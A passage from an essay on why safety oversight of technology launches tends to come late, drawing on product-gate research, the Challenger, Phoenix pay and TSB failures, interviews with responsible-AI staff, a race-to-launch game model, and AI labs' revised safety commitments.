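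The same foresight can make a late gate effective. If the team is certain that the gatekeeper will refuse a product without monitoring, it will include monitoring from the start, when it costs only 5. The gatekeeper may then never need to refuse anything. So the gate's timing matters less if the team believes the threat. That is hard to achieve because, on launch day, the company will be better off breaking its word. A rule set in advance helps with this, as it does with bias. So does a gatekeeper outside the company, who does not have to pay the 25.

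A check can also come too early. Most ideas never become products, and money spent designing oversight for an abandoned idea is wasted. If only one idea in ten reaches the market, designing oversight for every idea would cost the company 5 per idea and save it an average of 1.5. The company breaks even when a project has a one-in-three chance of launching, or one in nine if it counts harm to everyone. The best time is therefore probably the gate into full development, after the weakest ideas have been dropped but before engineers have settled the design. This fits Cooper's principle of making small bets first.

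The fivefold increase in cost is an assumption, and the real ratio will vary. A company that runs a model on its own servers may be able to add an output filter cheaply just before release. If the late cost were 12 instead of 25, the reviewer would order the oversight and the launch gate would work well enough. In the invented housing-benefit case, no amount of money could recover the missing records after launch.

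### Strict gates and novel products

Earlier oversight gives managers another reason to stop a project while it is still taking shape. Sethi and Iqbal warned in *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products* (2008) that when managers enforce gate criteria rigidly, projects become inflexible and teams fail to learn as they go, so novel products do worse in the market. A team building something new often discovers during development what the product should be. If it must still meet criteria that managers wrote before those discoveries, it may finish a product that matches the plan but that nobody wants.

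Gates can also end the wrong projects. *Get fat fast* examines whether stage-gate processes lead companies to drop projects that would have succeeded, particularly when teams initially underestimate the work. Such a project looks worse at each gate as the full workload becomes clear, even if it is still worth finishing.

Cooper answers that gates need not be rigid. In *Perspective* he describes shorter versions of the process for smaller projects, gates that require less paperwork, and spiral development, in which a team repeatedly builds and tests the product. Managers can also give a "conditional go", which approves a project provided the team completes certain actions. In Cooper and Edgett's survey, 75% of the businesses with the best commercial results had a flexible process, twice the proportion among those with the worst. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that discipline and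 flexibility can go together.

Cooper and Zhao (2026), in *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, point out that only 30% of the projects companies approve for development succeed in the market, and conclude that managers are poor at picking winners in advance. Since AI now lets teams build and test prototypes in days, they want gatekeepers to ask "is there a good reason not to move ahead?" If there isn't, they would give the project a conditional go and have the team learn from tests with customers.

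Cooper and Zhao recognise that a team can end up in a "perpetual-go machine", completing one short cycle of work after another while nobody reconsiders the project. They would give gatekeepers a live dashboard and have them meet whenever the figures worsen. They suggest that it show punctuality, economic value, the likelihood of success and the return on further spending, along with a recommendation to continue or stop. None of these measures directly covers harm to users or anyone else. Cooper and Zhao also found no existing dashboard that gives this kind of continuous support for product development.

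The proposal makes sense when the uncertainty is commercial and the company pays for its own mistakes. It is a poor rule for oversight, because someone would have to justify stopping before there was much evidence of harm. A conditional go could also recreate the price problem. If the condition is "add monitoring before launch", the team can postpone the work until it costs 25, and the gatekeeper will then have good reason to drop the condition.

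A company could instead let the team change the features, the customers and the price, but still require a log, an off switch and a named person with authority to use it. Requirements like these leave the team free to learn what the product should be, so Sethi and Iqbal's objection has little force against them. It has more force against a requirement that limits how the product works, such as a rule that every decision must have an explanation a customer can understand. Such a rule could exclude some useful designs, and managers would have to decide whether the protection was worth the loss.

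### From lost money to harm

The experiments on failing products probably understate how weak a late safety gate would be, because they concern a company that is losing its own money. In the valve study, the company would have borne the whole cost of continuing and the figures clearly favoured withdrawal, but about half the participants continued anyway. A harmful product can be profitable, particularly if other people bear most of the harm. Managers then see no commercial failure and have a good financial reason to go ahead.

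Safety evidence is also harder to interpret than the evidence in the valve study, where an analyst had put a value on both options. A reviewer of a new AI system may have a handful of worrying test results and no agreed way to convert them into a probability of harm. If early optimism distorts how people read plain sales figures, it can distort how they read this kind of evidence even more.

Other differences could make safety reviewers more careful. People may react more strongly to a risk of death than to a disappointing market share, and a company that fears a ruinous lawsuit has a large *h*. A safety reviewer can also ask for a repair, whereas participants in the valve study could only continue or withdraw. These experiments did not test decisions about physical danger, so the share of participants who kept the valve, 52%, is not an estimate of how many reviewers would approve an unsafe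 system.

A company's structure also affects how easily it can cancel a project. Klingebiel and Rammer (2021), in *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation*, found that firms which drop projects during development tend to run more projects and a wider range of them. Having more projects probably makes it easier to move people and money out of a cancelled one. Such firms also tend to have dedicated portfolio managers and to reward abandoning projects efficiently. An AI company that has put most of its computing power into one flagship model has fewer places to move its resources, so cancelling that model is likely to be harder.

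A company also needs to know whether its problem is optimism or cost, because the remedies are different. A fresh reviewer may read the evidence more honestly but will still find that oversight costs 25 and saves 15. An earlier review lowers the cost but doesn't make an enthusiastic team less optimistic. Launch records can help to distinguish the two problems. They should show reviewers playing down the warnings if optimism was to blame, or understanding them and judging the repair too expensive if cost was.

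## The case that readiness reviews come to accept known faults

Readiness reviews sometimes approve a launch even though people on the project know about a serious fault. Inquiries describe in detail how this happened in three failures: NASA's launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the Canadian government's launch of the Phoenix pay system in 2016, and the British bank TSB's move of its customers to a new computer platform in 2018.

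The inquiries point to three mechanisms. A standard can drift, as reviewers accept a little more of a fault each time nothing bad follows. People who know about a fault can stay silent, so that whoever makes the final decision does not learn of it. A fixed date can leave too little time for the tests that would have shown how bad the fault was. Challenger is the clearest case of drift, Phoenix of silence and TSB of a fixed date, though each involved more than one of these mechanisms.

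### How O-ring damage became acceptable

Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to a pressure test in 1977, when the joint opened under load although it was designed to close. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this mattered much. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Two memos in 1978 and 1979 made the same point, and the commission found no reply to either.

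In 1980 NASA classified the joint as having a backup, because the second ring was supposed to seal if the first one failed. But NASA acknowledged in the same entry that nobody could verify this once the pressure in the motor passed about 40% of its expected maximum. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected gas to touch the rings. Nobody raised the damage at the top-level readiness review for the next flight. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the joint had no dependable backup and changed its classification, and the shuttle kept flying.

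As flights confirmed the damage, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable. In July 1985 engineers found erosion on a backup ring, which meant that a primary seal had failed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on later launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. Because the same manager could impose and waive the constraint, it had the same weakness as the stopping rules that executives wrote for themselves in the product experiments.

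The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), argued that this was a mistake and not misconduct, and called the process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers would find damage that the design did not allow for, look for a cause and apply a fix, such as a change to the heat-resistant putty that protected the rings. The shuttle would then come back safely. Engineers came to expect some erosion, and they judged new damage against that expectation instead of the original design. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that NASA came to accept the risk because the repeated fixes seemed to work. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

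Psych Safety's summary of the book adds that Vaughan found no broken rules. Staff reinterpreted the damage through the formal readiness review. Such a process permits waivers, so an auditor checking only for compliance might have passed all six.

The safe flights were weaker evidence than they seemed. By the formula for clean tests, six flights without a disaster rule out only failure rates above about 39%, at 95% confidence. All 24 earlier shuttle flights together rule out only rates above about 12%. NASA's engineers also had test results and calculations, so they were not relying on the flight count alone. But Challenger launched in much colder weather than the earlier flights, so those flights were a poor guide to its risk.

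### What the top level of the review heard

NASA's flight readiness review had four levels. The Presidential Commission describes how it worked:

- At Level IV, contractors certified in writing that their parts of the shuttle were ready.
- At Level III, NASA's project managers at the space centres received those certificates and reviewed them.
- At Level II, the programme manager at the Johnson Space Center received an endorsement for every part of the shuttle.
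- At Level I, about two weeks before launch, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters chaired a conference of senior managers and contractors.

A mission management team took over 48 hours before launch and met a day ahead to deal with unfinished work and new problems.

Staff followed this procedure for Challenger. Yet the managers at Levels I and II did not know about the launch constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone and that the record would show it, but the commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in "several inches of paper" from the chain of reviews. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the commission also criticised Marshall for tending to contain serious problems and try to solve them internally.

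The commission thought the people in charge would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts, which suggests that better reporting could have saved the crew. On Vaughan's account, better reporting might have changed less, because the people closest to the fault had stopped seeing it as a danger. The commission's own evidence partly supports her. Level III managers believed the joint had an ample margin of safety as long as it passed a leak check at a certain pressure. If they had reported the erosion, they would probably have described it as a known problem within limits.

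I still think better reporting would have helped. Six waivers in a row might have worried a manager who had granted none of them, just as a new decision-maker was more willing to withdraw a failing product. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes both problems, with normalisation compounded by what Vaughan calls "structural secrecy", the lack of communication between layers of an organisation.

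### The burden of proof on the last night

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch site was forecast to be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. Robert Ebeling, who called the engineers together, later said they were "way below our data base", meaning they had no experience with the seals at such temperatures.

Thiokol's engineers and NASA managers spoke by telephone at 5.45 that evening. Judson Lovingood, the deputy shuttle project manager at Marshall, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into, and decided not to inform Level II. In a second call, Thiokol presented charts on the earlier damage and at first recommended in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C). Its management then reversed the recommendation,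 although its engineers continued to object. The commission noted that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

A readiness review normally requires the people responsible for a part to show that it is ready. That night, the engineers instead had to show that flying was unsafe, and Columbia Magazine reports that they did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers.

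When the evidence is thin, whoever sets the burden of proof effectively decides whether the shuttle flies. Suppose, to invent an example, that the evidence can only narrow the chance of a seal failing in the cold to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 4, and everyone agrees that the highest acceptable risk is 1 in 100. The engineers can't show that the risk is below 1 in 100 or that it is above it, so the shuttle stays on the ground if they must prove that the risk is acceptable and flies if they must prove that it isn't.

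The managers could fairly argue that a programme that stops for every worry nobody can quantify will never fly, and that Thiokol had certified earlier flights despite the erosion. But those approvals had made flying the default, so the engineers had to argue against it with data that only a cold launch or new tests could have supplied.

### What recurred with Columbia

In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had come off during launch and damaged the left wing. Foam had struck shuttles many times before. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a "pattern of acceptance" across the organisation, which had tolerated foam problems "without sufficient engineering justification". It also criticised the lack of objections from the programme's safety processes, which were meant to provide checks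 and balances.

The board's phrase about justification offers a way to tell drift from ordinary learning. Engineers sometimes discover that a standard was stricter than necessary, and they should then relax it. But they need a reason to think that the damage will stay within limits, and a run of safe landings is not such a reason.

Vaughan's later article *System Effects* explains why staff found it hard to see the danger. NASA treated the shuttle as a working vehicle, but it was still experimental, and many of its parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission. With so many anomalies, neither eroded O-rings nor loose foam stood out.

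The Columbia inquiry is not fully independent support for her theory, however, because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that applies it, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* points out. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board's list of organisational causes, which also includes years of limited resources, changing priorities and schedule pressure. Still, the recurrence is discouraging whichever cause mattered most. NASA had received a detailed public account of the Challenger failure, yet 17 years after Challenger the board found that NASA's management practices were "as much a cause" of the Columbia accident as the foam, as quoted by the Center for Public Integrity.

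### Phoenix and the missing bad news

Canada's government wanted to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 public servants. It expected to save about C$70 million a year, largely by employing fewer pay advisers, who process pay and correct errors. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) called the result "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight".

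The trouble began in 2012, when IBM, the contractor, said the software would cost C$274 million to build and introduce. The government had approved C$155 million, and the department in charge did not ask for more. The three executives running the project cut the work to fit the budget, removing or deferring more than 100 important functions, including the ability to process retroactive pay. They planned to add the functions only after all 101 departments and agencies had moved to the new system and depended on it.

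Auditors later checked 111 of the 984 functions that the department had said pay advisers would need at launch. Thirty were missing. Of the other 81, 20% had failed their tests, and nobody had retested them. So roughly four in ten of the functions they checked were either missing or known to have failed.

The project had planned to test whether Phoenix was ready by piloting it in one department while the old system went on paying people. In June 2015 the executives cancelled the pilot because Phoenix had major defects and was unstable, and because there was no time to reschedule without delaying the launch. They kept the launch despite this good evidence that the system wasn't ready.

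The executives also knew that the new pay centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, was struggling. Each of its 460 advisers was supposed to handle 200 employees' files before Phoenix and 400 afterwards. In July 2015 each could manage about 150. The executives kept the target of 400, more than two and a half times that number.

A formal readiness review followed in January 2016. The executives had authority over the outside reviewers, helped write the questions and approved the list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. The reviewers raised significant concerns about security, future upgrades and the lack of tested contingency plans, but concluded that Phoenix was ready to launch on schedule.

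The consulting firm Gartner did a separate review, which was more independent because another part of government, the Treasury Board Secretariat, had commissioned it. Gartner warned on 11 February that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simpler needs and running the old system alongside the new one. The executives did not consider Gartner's findings before the launch.

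Fourteen departments and agencies had also raised significant concerns in January. Project representatives told a meeting of more than 30 senior officials that the problems were solved or had workarounds. They also warned that a delay would be risky, since the government lacked the money and pay advisers to keep the old system running. Earlier decisions had made that safe alternative difficult. The officials had no power to block the launch.

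On 18 February the executives told the deputy minister, the department's most senior official, that everything was ready. Their briefing papers left out the significant problems and Gartner's warnings. Phoenix executives, or people who reported to them, chaired most of the project's many committees. Department files showed that four internal audits had been planned, but none took place. The deputy minister therefore had no independent source to contradict the briefing.

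Nobody recorded a decision to go live with Phoenix. The first 34 departments and agencies moved to it on 24 February 2016, and the other 67 followed on 21 April. The error rate in employees' pay rose from 30% in early April 2016 to about 51% a year later. By the end of June 2017, the government had more than C$520 million in underpayments and overpayments to settle and over 494,500 outstanding pay requests.

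The Auditor General said that the executives did not understand the importance of the warnings and may not have grasped the full extent of the problems, which is a more cautious reading than a simple cover-up. Both of the earlier explanations are therefore relevant. Cost led the executives to remove functions, and misplaced confidence then seems to have made them discount the evidence that the remaining system didn't work. An independent report to the deputy minister would have been valuable in either case. The Auditor General recommended mandatory independent reviews at a project's key decision points, with the conclusions going to the deputy minister, and the Treasury Board Secretariat agreed.

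### TSB and the fixed date

TSB had about 5.2 million customers and rented its computer systems from its former owner, Lloyds. The Spanish bank Sabadell had taken over TSB and wanted to move it to a version of Sabadell's own platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run the new system.

TSB planned to make the main move on 5 November 2017. The bank later acknowledged that this date had been "based on very little information" and had served as a "forcing mechanism" to make people work quickly, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), which sets out one of the bank's two regulatory penalties. The authority criticised the bank for planning "right to left", which means choosing the end date first and fitting the work into the time available, instead of estimating how long the tasks will take and setting the date from that.

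A fixed launch date cuts into testing most because testing comes last. If building the system takes two months longer than planned and the launch date does not change, testing loses two months.

In September 2017 TSB postponed the move, and nine days later it told the public to expect it in early 2018, almost a month before it finished the new plan. The plan assumed a delay of only four months, although some parts of the work were as much as seven months late, according to the BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. Slaughter and May, the law firm that investigated for the bank, criticised the board for not asking about this obvious mismatch.

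The new plan emphasised testing, but work soon fell behind again, and the bank departed from its testing plans to keep the date. The platform had two data centres meant to share the live traffic, so that one could take over if the other failed. TSB had intended to test both together, but in the last weeks it accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. Finextra's *TSB and Banco Sabadell slammed in meltdown post-mortem* reports that SABIS wanted to avoid interrupting cash machine services, and the bank had no separate environment for performance tests. The concern was reasonable, but TSB considered only the risk of running the full test and overlooked the risk of skipping it. Its technology staff made the decision informally, without documenting it or referring it to anyone more senior.

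TSB had also relaxed some standards. When internet banking missed its original target in performance tests, the bank lowered the target, according to Tech Monitor's *TSB's Slaughter and May Report*. A few services had moved to the platform early, and some suffered outages or slow recoveries. TSB treated these as expected dips in service that would disappear as the platform matured.

The board received a go-live memo of 972 pages. The final report on performance testing arrived on the afternoon before the board met. It noted that the tests of digital banking had not covered both centres together, but the memo summarising the tests did not explicitly mention this.

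Even the number of known defects is in dispute. Tech Monitor reports that Slaughter and May counted 4,424 still open at launch. TSB counted 4,396 and said only 98 were relevant to the move, which the law firm rejected. The BBC gives a narrower figure from the same investigation, reporting more than 2,000 defects relating to testing, of which the board had heard about roughly 800. A readiness criterion based on open defects means little unless people agree beforehand which defects count.

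TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, and it could not realistically move them back. The account data transferred successfully, but up to 1.9 million people could not bank online, some for several weeks. The two data centres had inconsistent settings, which testing both might have revealed. The BBC put the cost to the bank at £330 million.

TSB (2019) disagreed with parts of the investigation. Its board said that the evidence it saw "signalled readiness", including nine successful dress rehearsals and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. That defence is partly convincing, since the regulator found that nobody had referred the crucial test decision to the board. But a pilot with 1,600 users is weak evidence of how a platform will perform with millions. Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown* quotes Slaughter and May's conclusion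 that live trials were too small to reveal the problems.

IBM, which came in to help after the failure, said it had seen no evidence of rigorous go-live criteria. According to Finextra's *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration*, TSB called this a very early hypothesis formed after three days' work.

### The penalties at TSB

In December 2022, more than four and a half years after the launch, the Financial Conduct Authority fined TSB £29.75 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £18.9 million, according to the Bank of England. *Managing migration and go live risk* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2023) reports that the bank also paid about £32.7 million in redress to customers. The other costs of the failure were far larger than the fines, so those costs alone would have given TSB ample reason to delay if it had foreseen the outcome.

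The penalty on an individual is more unusual. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 (*Final Notice*, 2023). He had assured the board that SABIS was ready, relying on a letter from the supplier dated about two weeks before the launch. Parts of the letter described what SABIS and its subcontractors expected or intended to do, but the board needed to know what they had finished. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had properly examined its subcontractors' assurances, and the board's papers did not include the letter.

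Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* advised senior managers to verify such statements and attach them to their own assurances. This would make it harder to turn a hopeful letter into a firm statement of readiness on its way to the board. But the personal duty that Abarca breached had applied to him since March 2016, two years before the launch, and did not prevent the launch. The fine held him to account for the assurance afterwards. It may make other managers more careful, but one penalty, imposed five years after the event, is little evidence either way.

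### Launches that reviews did change

Inquiries examine systems that failed, so they cannot show how often reviewers accept a known fault and no harm follows.

Suppose reviewers accept a known fault in 600 of 1,000 launches, and 30 of those launches go badly wrong. They know of no fault in the other 400, and 4 of those go badly wrong. Accepting a fault raises the risk from 1% to 5%, but 95% of launches with an accepted fault still go well. Investigators who study only the 34 failures will find an accepted fault in 30 of them, or 88%, and might conclude that accepting a fault usually ends in disaster. They could not calculate either risk from the failures alone.

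This seriously limits what the three cases can prove. If every shuttle mission had anomalies, a rule against flying with any known fault would have grounded the shuttle permanently. Vaughan's history partly avoids this problem because it follows the decisions before the earlier, successful flights as well as the last one. The Auditor General relied partly on emails written before Phoenix went live, which reduces the risk that people remembered warnings as clearer than they were. Neither compares its case with projects that turned out well.

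The same records do contain reviews that changed a launch. On 27 January 1986, the day before the accident, NASA's mission management team called off that day's Challenger launch because of high crosswinds. It then asked the relevant staff whether anything might prevent a launch the next day, and nobody raised a concern about the boosters. Unlike the O-ring problem, wind was easy to measure, seemed likely to delay the launch by only a day, and did not require anyone to admit that earlier flights had been unsafe.

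TSB's postponement in 2017 was a larger change, delaying the bank's main launch by more than five months. Abarca, whom the regulator later fined, was instrumental in the decision. The regulator also accepted that he and the bank believed throughout that they would not go ahead until they were ready. But the delay helped only if people used the time to finish the work, and when that work fell behind, TSB dropped part of the testing before it would move the new date.

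## The case that those who want delay have no power before release

The engineers who objected to launching Challenger could not stop the launch, and the departments that had doubts about Phoenix could not stop that one either. On one view, this is normal in technology projects and explains why oversight comes late. The people who want more time tend to be staff without authority or members of the public who have never seen the system, while those who could delay the launch are under pressure to release before a competitor does. If this is right, a company could foresee a harm, judge it without bias and know of an affordable remedy, and still launch without the remedy.

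### Staff who can advise but not delay

Many technology companies employ people to work on "responsible AI", a label that covers fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom did or had done this work at large companies. The interviewees' coworkers were usually friendly, but conflict arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the time and money, and the ethics staff had no authority to require changes. One former engineer said that no vice-president would support the team in "getting in the way of somebody's product launch".

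Product teams often consulted the ethics staff only after they had trained a model, when there was little time for anything except hurried fixes. Staff who reviewed a product at the concept stage had better experiences, and their suggestions could change its direction. They had no more formal authority at that stage than later, so some of their apparent powerlessness comes from the difficulty of making late changes, but the product team usually chose when to consult them.

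Staff who wanted delay also had to justify it financially. One intern worked at a company that made money by keeping users engaged. To justify slowing the product down, his team had to show that the company would lose more by doing nothing, and he never saw evidence strong enough. The burden of proof was on the people who wanted to wait, as it was the night before the Challenger launch.

For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021), Madaio, Egede and colleagues helped 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies plan tests of how well their systems worked for different demographic groups. Many teams felt pressure to deploy before doing any such test. Their companies seemed to choose new markets for commercial reasons, without waiting for the results. Seven teams attended both planning workshops, held two to six weeks apart. The researchers had encouraged them to continue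 planning in between, but none had discussed it.

For an earlier study, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations. Most commonly, the organisations acted only when the press or regulators pushed them. Eleven of the 26 did their responsible-AI work as volunteers, on top of their official jobs. In several cases, though, volunteers investigated possible bias in models heading for deployment, and their results led the company to create a full-time team. People without formal authority can therefore sometimes act before release, but they take on extra work to do so.

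Rakova and colleagues held a workshop at which several groups asked for the power to veto AI systems. The groups wanted individual employees, oversight committees, investors and board members to have this power, and no other consideration to override it.

Conditions have improved since those interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. Those from 2023 onwards describe more jobs dedicated to responsible AI and more routine fairness testing. Some leading firms now require AI tools to meet risk thresholds before deployment, and some teams consider bias while still defining the problem.

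Power has changed less. More than 120 of the 161 studies, including some of the most recent, reported that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Leaders often resisted it when it would cost money or delay a launch. Companies also still tend to involve users only after settling a product's main features.

The same review suggests a different explanation. More than 120 of the studies also found that practitioners lacked the expertise or training to do the work well, and a reviewer who cannot say what counts as fair is easy to overrule. In the study by Ali and colleagues, engineers asked whether they should aim for 80% or 85% on a fairness measure, and often there was no clear answer. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on 26 interviews across 23 countries, concluded that projects need agreed definitions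 of fairness, ways to measure it and formal processes for including it. Without these, a veto would be of limited use, because staff could stop a launch but not tell the team what would allow it to proceed.

Almost all of this evidence comes from asking practitioners about their work, and only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments. People whose job is to raise concerns may overrate their importance and best remember the times they were refused. The bias could also run the other way, since many of the more than 150 people Ali and colleagues contacted declined to take part, some because of confidentiality agreements. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) note in *Owning Ethics* that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch, so a successful objection may leave no public trace. The interviews are good evidence of how staff lose these arguments, but they can't establish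 how often this happens.

### Why outsiders arrive late

Journalists, courts and users can all force a company to change a product, but usually only after its release. Madaio and colleagues point out that outside testers without early access can test only deployed systems, possibly after those systems have hurt someone. A journalist needs a product to try or an employee willing to leak. Users can't abandon a service they have never used. A claimant in court generally has to show an injury, or at least an imminent one, and before release the company holds nearly all the evidence about what the system might do.

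Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked on ethics at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees. They concluded that companies do not address the biases their own researchers find until somebody challenges the product publicly. They cite an outside audit of commercial software that guessed people's gender from their faces. The auditors could test the software because it was already on sale, and they found that its accuracy differed by gender and skin tone.

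Future victims also don't know that they will be harmed. In the invented housing-benefit case, nobody could have organised the 6,000 applicants before the software refused them, but the supplier and the managers knew exactly what they would gain from launching on time.

The people a system affects may have no representative even when a company consults outsiders. One team in the study by Madaio and colleagues was building fraud detection for money-transfer companies. Government auditors wanted a strict model, while the companies wanted one that would flag fewer of their clients. The team made the two sides meet, and eventually "gave in to the commercial point of view". Nobody had invited the people whose transfers the model might wrongly flag. Like the companies, they probably wanted fewer false alarms, but they also had an interest in which groups the false alarms fell on, and the discussion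 did not cover fairness.

A law can give outsiders power before release by requiring a company to show them its evidence or get their approval. Without such a law, they depend on the company to invite them.

### How a rival changes the decision

Managers who do have the power to delay a launch may feel unable to use it. An executive told Metcalf and colleagues that a company puts itself at a disadvantage by following ethical rules that "kind of don't even exist".

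In a simple model, two companies are about to launch similar products, and each can either test its product fully or launch early. The table gives their profits.

| | Company B tests fully | Company B launches early |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A tests fully** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| **Company A launches early** | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

If B tests fully, A earns 14 by launching early and 10 by testing. If B launches early, A earns 6 by launching early and 4 by testing. A is therefore better off launching early whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both launch early and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had tested.

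The problem arises even though nobody in this example is careless or misinformed, and giving A's safety staff a veto would not solve it if B still launched early. A's profit would fall from 6 to 4, B's would rise from 6 to 14, and the public would still have one poorly tested product.

The companies may do better if they expect to face the same choice repeatedly, as AI developers do with each new model. Suppose each company tests fully until the other launches early, and then always launches early. The first company to launch early gains 4 in that round (14 instead of 10) and loses 4 in every later round (6 instead of 10). If each round is followed by another with probability *q*, the company can expect *q*/(1 − *q*) later rounds. Launching early first brings no net gain when that number is at least 1, which happens when *q* is at least one half.

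This arrangement works only if each company can see whether the other really tested. It also fails if the companies think the race is nearly over. A company that expects the next model to give someone a permanent lead will put *q* close to zero and launch early. The belief that powerful AI is near may therefore weaken cooperation when the consequences would be most serious.

The figure of 14 depends on the early product working. A company that foresees a failure like TSB's has a selfish reason to wait. The dilemma is worst for harms that fall mostly on other people or that appear after the company has taken the market.

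### Promises that depend on rivals

Two leading AI companies take this problem seriously in their published rules. Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

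In the model, this clause protects OpenAI from being the company that earns 4. There is also a safety argument for the clause, since OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to give a criminal dangerous instructions if a rival's model will provide them. But that argument applies mainly to misuse. If the danger is that a model will act against its developer's wishes, a second unsafe model adds a danger of its own. The clause also makes one company's safeguards depend partly on the least careful developer, and if every company had such a clause, a single early release could loosen safeguards at all of them.

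Anthropic's case is clearer because the company removed a promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would need. According to the original text, as quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe this as a commitment to pause.

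Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the hard stop. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026) reports that a more flexible "Frontier Safety Roadmap" replaced it, leaving the company to decide whether to continue development. The new policy also provides for risk reports and external review of them. One appendix of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". Version 3.4, in effect from 8 July, keeps that appendix and the same main sections.

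Anthropic's explanation closely matches the model. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could become less safe (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). According to Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

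Anthropic gave competition as its reason for the revision, which is strong evidence that competition affects what companies will promise. It is weaker evidence that competition left Anthropic no choice, because any developer can justify continuing by claiming to be more responsible than its rivals. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believed the company had broken its commitments. The revision also shows that a stopping rule is weak if its author can rewrite it, as the experiments on failing products had already suggested.

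Anthropic could still delay after dropping its promise to pause. In November 2026, nine months later, it postponed training its next model, though no published promise required it to. But a voluntary delay depends on the company's leaders wanting one, so employees and outsiders cannot insist on it. OpenAI's proposal that month for laboratories to agree on limits to AI capability addresses the dilemma more directly, since each company would have some assurance that the others would wait too.

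### Resignation as a last resort

Employees who can't delay a project can leave and say why. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and announced he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) also reports his complaint that the two companies were focused more on beating each other.

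Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Giving up that money makes his sincerity easier to believe, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied and largely agreed with him about the danger. He wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and said that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*.

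By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. It had paused some of its work in August.

Other senior safety staff had left OpenAI before Robinson. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the heads of ethics and of safety systems among the departures that year. The Next Web traces the pattern back to May 2024, when OpenAI dissolved a team that it had promised 20% of its computing power. Jan Leike, one of that team's leaders, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

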